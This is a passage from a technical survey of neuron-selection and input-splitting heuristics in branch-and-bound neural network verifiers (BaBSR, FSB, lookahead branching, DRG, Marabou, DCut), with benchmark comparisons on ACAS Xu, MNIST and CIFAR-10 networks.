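2. Compute real bounds for both cases of each candidate, and split the one whose worse case has the tightest bound.

The shortlist saves time and also helps determine which neuron to split. In the three-neuron network, splitting either w or x + y leaves a worst bound of 3.02. The second step alone would rank them equally, but the first step has already removed w.

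De Palma and colleagues also changed the score, replacing the maximum in BaBSR's formula with a minimum. They say this favors splits that help both when the ReLU is on and when it is off, but the printed formula does the opposite. For w = b = 1 and a range of [−2, 2], the estimated improvements are 1.5 when the ReLU is off and 0.5 when it is on. BaBSR's score is the smaller of these, 0.5, while the new score is the larger, 1.5. The error may have little effect on FSB, since its second step does reward splits that improve the worse case.

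Their experiments kept the bounding method fixed and varied only the choice of neuron, so they measure its effect directly. The table gives average times, shares of timeouts and average numbers of subproblems on three CIFAR-10 networks:

| Network | BaBSR's score | Changed score alone | FSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 823 s, 20%, 146,700 | 704 s, 17%, 125,989 | 546 s, 12%, 85,434 |
| Wide | 524 s, 11%, 67,496 | 300 s, 6%, 38,477 | 247 s, 6%, 20,324 |
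| Deep | 234 s, 4%, 15,443 | 256 s, 4%, 13,573 | 32 s, 0%, 1,702 |

FSB reduced the number of subproblems by 42% on the Base network and by 89% on the Deep network. It was also faster on all three networks than Lu and Kumar's method, which uses a trained neural network to choose the splits. De Palma and colleagues discuss ReluVal and Neurify among earlier branch-and-bound verifiers, but FSB builds on BaBSR.

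The choice of score doesn't always matter this much. Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, compared several scores on one ReLU network. BaBSR's main score verified 45.6% of the cases, the backup score 45.0%, and the two together 46.2%. Their own, more precise estimate verified 46.0% alone and 46.2% with the backup score. They suggest that the backup score has the most influence on the result, although it verified the fewest cases when used alone.

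### Looking two splits ahead

Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, call FSB the standard rule in recent work and the best one available in α,β-CROWN. They extended it to simulate two splits in a row. This can help in the three-neuron network, where the worst bound is 2.02 after splits at x + y and x − y but still 3.02 after splits at w and x + y.

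Simulating many splits takes a lot of computation, so Davis and colleagues do it only in the first five rounds of the search, when a bad choice matters most, and then return to FSB. On proofs that required a search, the average time for solved cases fell by 8% to 22% across six image networks. The number of solved cases rose only from 411 to 413.

The method helped Marabou more on one benchmark, where the number of solved cases rose from 30 to 47 with BaBSR's score, but made little difference on the larger MNIST networks. Davis and colleagues took the idea from solvers for logic problems and integer programs and don't cite Neurify.

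### Using the spurious counterexample

When Neurify's solver finds a counterexample, Neurify tests it on the real network. If the counterexample is spurious, Neurify chooses a neuron to split without using it, even though it shows where in the region the bounds are too loose. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) uses the spurious counterexample to choose the split.

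Their score is the directional relaxation gap (DRG). Let z* be a neuron's pre-activation at the spurious counterexample. For an upper bound on the output, the score is

w · (upper line at z* − ReLU(z*)) if w is positive, and 0 otherwise.

The paper works with lower bounds, so its signs are reversed. "Directional" refers to the sign of w, which decides whether the output bound uses the neuron's upper or lower line. α-CROWN can improve the lower line by adjusting its slope, but the upper line is fixed until the search splits the neuron. Li and colleagues therefore count only the error of the upper line. When they included both errors on the CIFAR-10 Base network, the average number of branches rose from 578 to 43,855 among cases both versions solved.

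DRG finds the point without a linear solver by taking the corner of the input box where the linear output bound is largest. This is fast enough to do for thousands of subproblems at once on a GPU. Unlike the point from Neurify's solver, however, this corner may violate the conditions of earlier splits and so lie outside the subproblem.

In the three-neuron network, the point has x = 1 and w = 0.01. The coefficient of y is zero, so the program picks the lower end, y = −1. The upper line for w equals the ReLU at w = 0.01, so this neuron scores 0. The pre-activation x + y is 0, and its upper line there is 1 above the ReLU. The pre-activation x − y is 2, and its upper line there equals the ReLU. DRG therefore splits x + y.

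Li and colleagues illustrate their idea with two equally weighted neurons. One has the range [−2, 18] and the value 8 at the spurious counterexample, and the other has the range [−4, 4] and the value 0. Their upper lines are too high by 1 and 2 at these values, so DRG chooses the narrower neuron. This shows that the neuron with the wider range can have the smaller error, but BaBSR's backup score is also higher for the narrower neuron, because the largest possible errors are 1.8 and 2. If the wider neuron instead had the range [−4, 16] and the value 12, its largest possible error would be 3.2 but its error at the counterexample would be only 0.8, so BaBSR's backup score would be higher for the wider neuron and DRG's for the narrower one.

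The authors built DRG into α,β-CROWN and compared it with BaBSR's score and FSB. The table shows average numbers of branches and average times:

| Network | BaBSR's score | DRG | FSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 Deep | 1,699 in 9.8 s | 8 in 7.1 s | 6 in 10.3 s |
| CIFAR-10 Wide | 33,533 in 25.2 s | 52,884 in 30.9 s | 19,768 in 19.6 s |
| CIFAR-10 Base | 63,474 in 40.7 s | 48,757 in 29.4 s | 34,936 in 26.1 s |
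| MNIST ConvBig | 911 in 8.5 s | 996 in 9.6 s | 651 in 8.4 s |

FSB needed the fewest branches on all four networks and the least time on three. DRG had the lowest median time on all three CIFAR-10 networks, so it seems to do well on typical cases and badly on a few hard ones. DRG is an alternative to FSB that takes little compute, but it isn't a clear improvement.

In another experiment, Li and colleagues replaced w in the DRG score with the gradient of the real network at the spurious counterexample, and the average number of branches on the Deep network rose from 8 to 310,939. This gradient is zero for any neuron that is off at that point, so the program overlooks many neurons. The result doesn't apply to Neurify's gradient interval, which avoids this problem because it covers every slope that is possible in the region.

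The paper cites Neurify as an example of a verifier, but not for its gradient ranking or its use of spurious counterexamples. The paper describes its own approach as based on counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, an older method that uses each spurious counterexample to decide where a simplified model needs more detail.

### Where input splitting survived

Splitting neurons is the accepted approach for image networks. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (Ferrari, Müller and colleagues, 2022) considers only ReLU splits because dividing a high-dimensional input region is inefficient. It cites Bunel and colleagues for evidence that ReLU splits work far better, although Neurify had switched from input splits to ReLU splits in 2018.

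ACAS Xu is different because its networks have only five inputs. In tests by Bunel and colleagues on 188 ACAS Xu properties, the most successful program halved inputs, using the quick bounds described above to choose each cut. It solved 98.4% of the properties within an hour, while Reluplex solved 79.3% in two hours. Two simpler programs, one that always halved the widest input and one that split the first uncertain ReLU, performed about as well as each other. In these tests, choosing the input carefully and using tight bounds mattered more than the kind of split.

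Marabou's Split-and-Conquer mode can split either inputs or ReLUs. It divides a problem into parts and gives each a time limit. If a part runs out of time, Marabou divides it into four smaller parts and gives each a limit 1.5 times as long. If the search begins with at least four parts and finishes with a proof, less than a quarter of all attempts time out.

To divide the input region, Marabou can simply halve the widest input. To divide by neurons, it computes the polarity

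(l + u)/(u − l)

of each uncertain ReLU and picks the one closest to zero among the earliest 5%. A range of [−5, 5] has polarity 0 and [−1, 9] has 0.8. A polarity near zero suggests that the two cases will be about equally hard, which is useful when separate cores work on them. But polarity ignores both the size of the error and its effect on the output. In the three-neuron network, all three neurons have polarity 0, including w.

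*Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks* compares the two kinds of split in the same program. The table gives the number of proofs within an hour per case. The undivided runs used one processor core and the others used eight:

| Benchmark | Inputs | Cases | Undivided | Dividing inputs | Dividing by ReLUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 180 | 101 | 130 | 125 |
| TinyTaxiNet | 128 or 2,048 | 200 | 141 | 110 | 147 |
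| MNIST | 784 | 300 | 140 | 78 | 181 |

The TinyTaxiNet networks estimate an aircraft's position on a taxiway from a camera image. On both image benchmarks, dividing the inputs on eight cores produced fewer proofs than solving the undivided problem on one core. On ACAS Xu, dividing the inputs was slightly better than dividing by ReLUs. Marabou also splits ReLUs while it solves each part, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of how the problem is divided. It is still stronger evidence for neuron splitting than the original Neurify experiments, because the solver stays the same.

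The paper treats Neurify as a competitor and traces Split-and-Conquer to a parallel method for logic problems. Marabou does use ReluVal's symbolic intervals to tighten its bounds, but in these tests it used them only for networks with at most ten inputs.

α,β-CROWN also split inputs on ACAS Xu in the 2025 clipping experiments by Zhou and colleagues. On the benchmark where Neurify reported its 20-fold speedup, the strongest current verifier therefore divides the problem in the same way as ReluVal, though with much tighter bounds.

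### Cutting the input region along a neuron's boundary

*Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification* (Hjort and Rezine, 2026) combines the two kinds of split. Its program, DCut, divides the input region, as ReluVal does, but uses a neuron to determine where to cut. Hjort and Rezine built DCut on ReluVal's code and added Neurify's sloping lines.

Their example is a network that computes the larger of two inputs in [0, 1]:

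f = ReLU(x) + ReLU(y − x).

The output never exceeds 1, but Neurify's linear relaxation gives an upper bound of 3/2. Repeatedly halving the ranges of x and y can't complete the proof, because the sign of y − x stays uncertain in the box at the corner x = y = 1. A single cut along y = x completes it, because the output is y on one side and x on the other.

But the two sides are triangles, and ReluVal's method needs boxes. DCut rotates the coordinates so that one axis follows y − x, then uses a linear solver to find a box that contains each triangle. These linear programs involve only the inputs and the earlier cuts. In the example, the rotated box has twice the area of the triangle, and the upper bound on the output for the side with y ≥ x is still 3/2. DCut then repeats the pass in the original coordinates, with the added constraint that y − x is never negative on this side. The formula for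 the output becomes y, which is at most 1.

Neurify would split the same neuron here and reach the same two formulas, but DCut also recomputes the neurons' ranges over the rotated box and uses any improvement in later cuts. For a neuron in a deeper layer, DCut produces up to three parts, which match Liu and colleagues' three cases. Unlike Neurify's search, this procedure isn't guaranteed to end.

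Hjort and Rezine compared DCut with ReluVal on ACAS Xu. DCut analyzed fewer subproblems in 93.53% of the cases, sometimes by a wide margin. In one case for property φ1, DCut finished with 17,532 safe subproblems and ReluVal with 621,592. In one case for φ3, DCut finished with 64 and ReluVal with 33,000.

The baseline makes these reductions hard to interpret. If it was the 2018 version of ReluVal, which uses constants, some of the gain comes from Neurify's sloping lines rather than the cuts. Later releases of ReluVal already use sloping lines and would be a fairer comparison. The paper also doesn't test DCut against Neurify, although both divide a problem at neurons. The smaller trees rarely saved time, with DCut faster than ReluVal in only 11.58% of the cases, because solving linear programs for every cut is slow.
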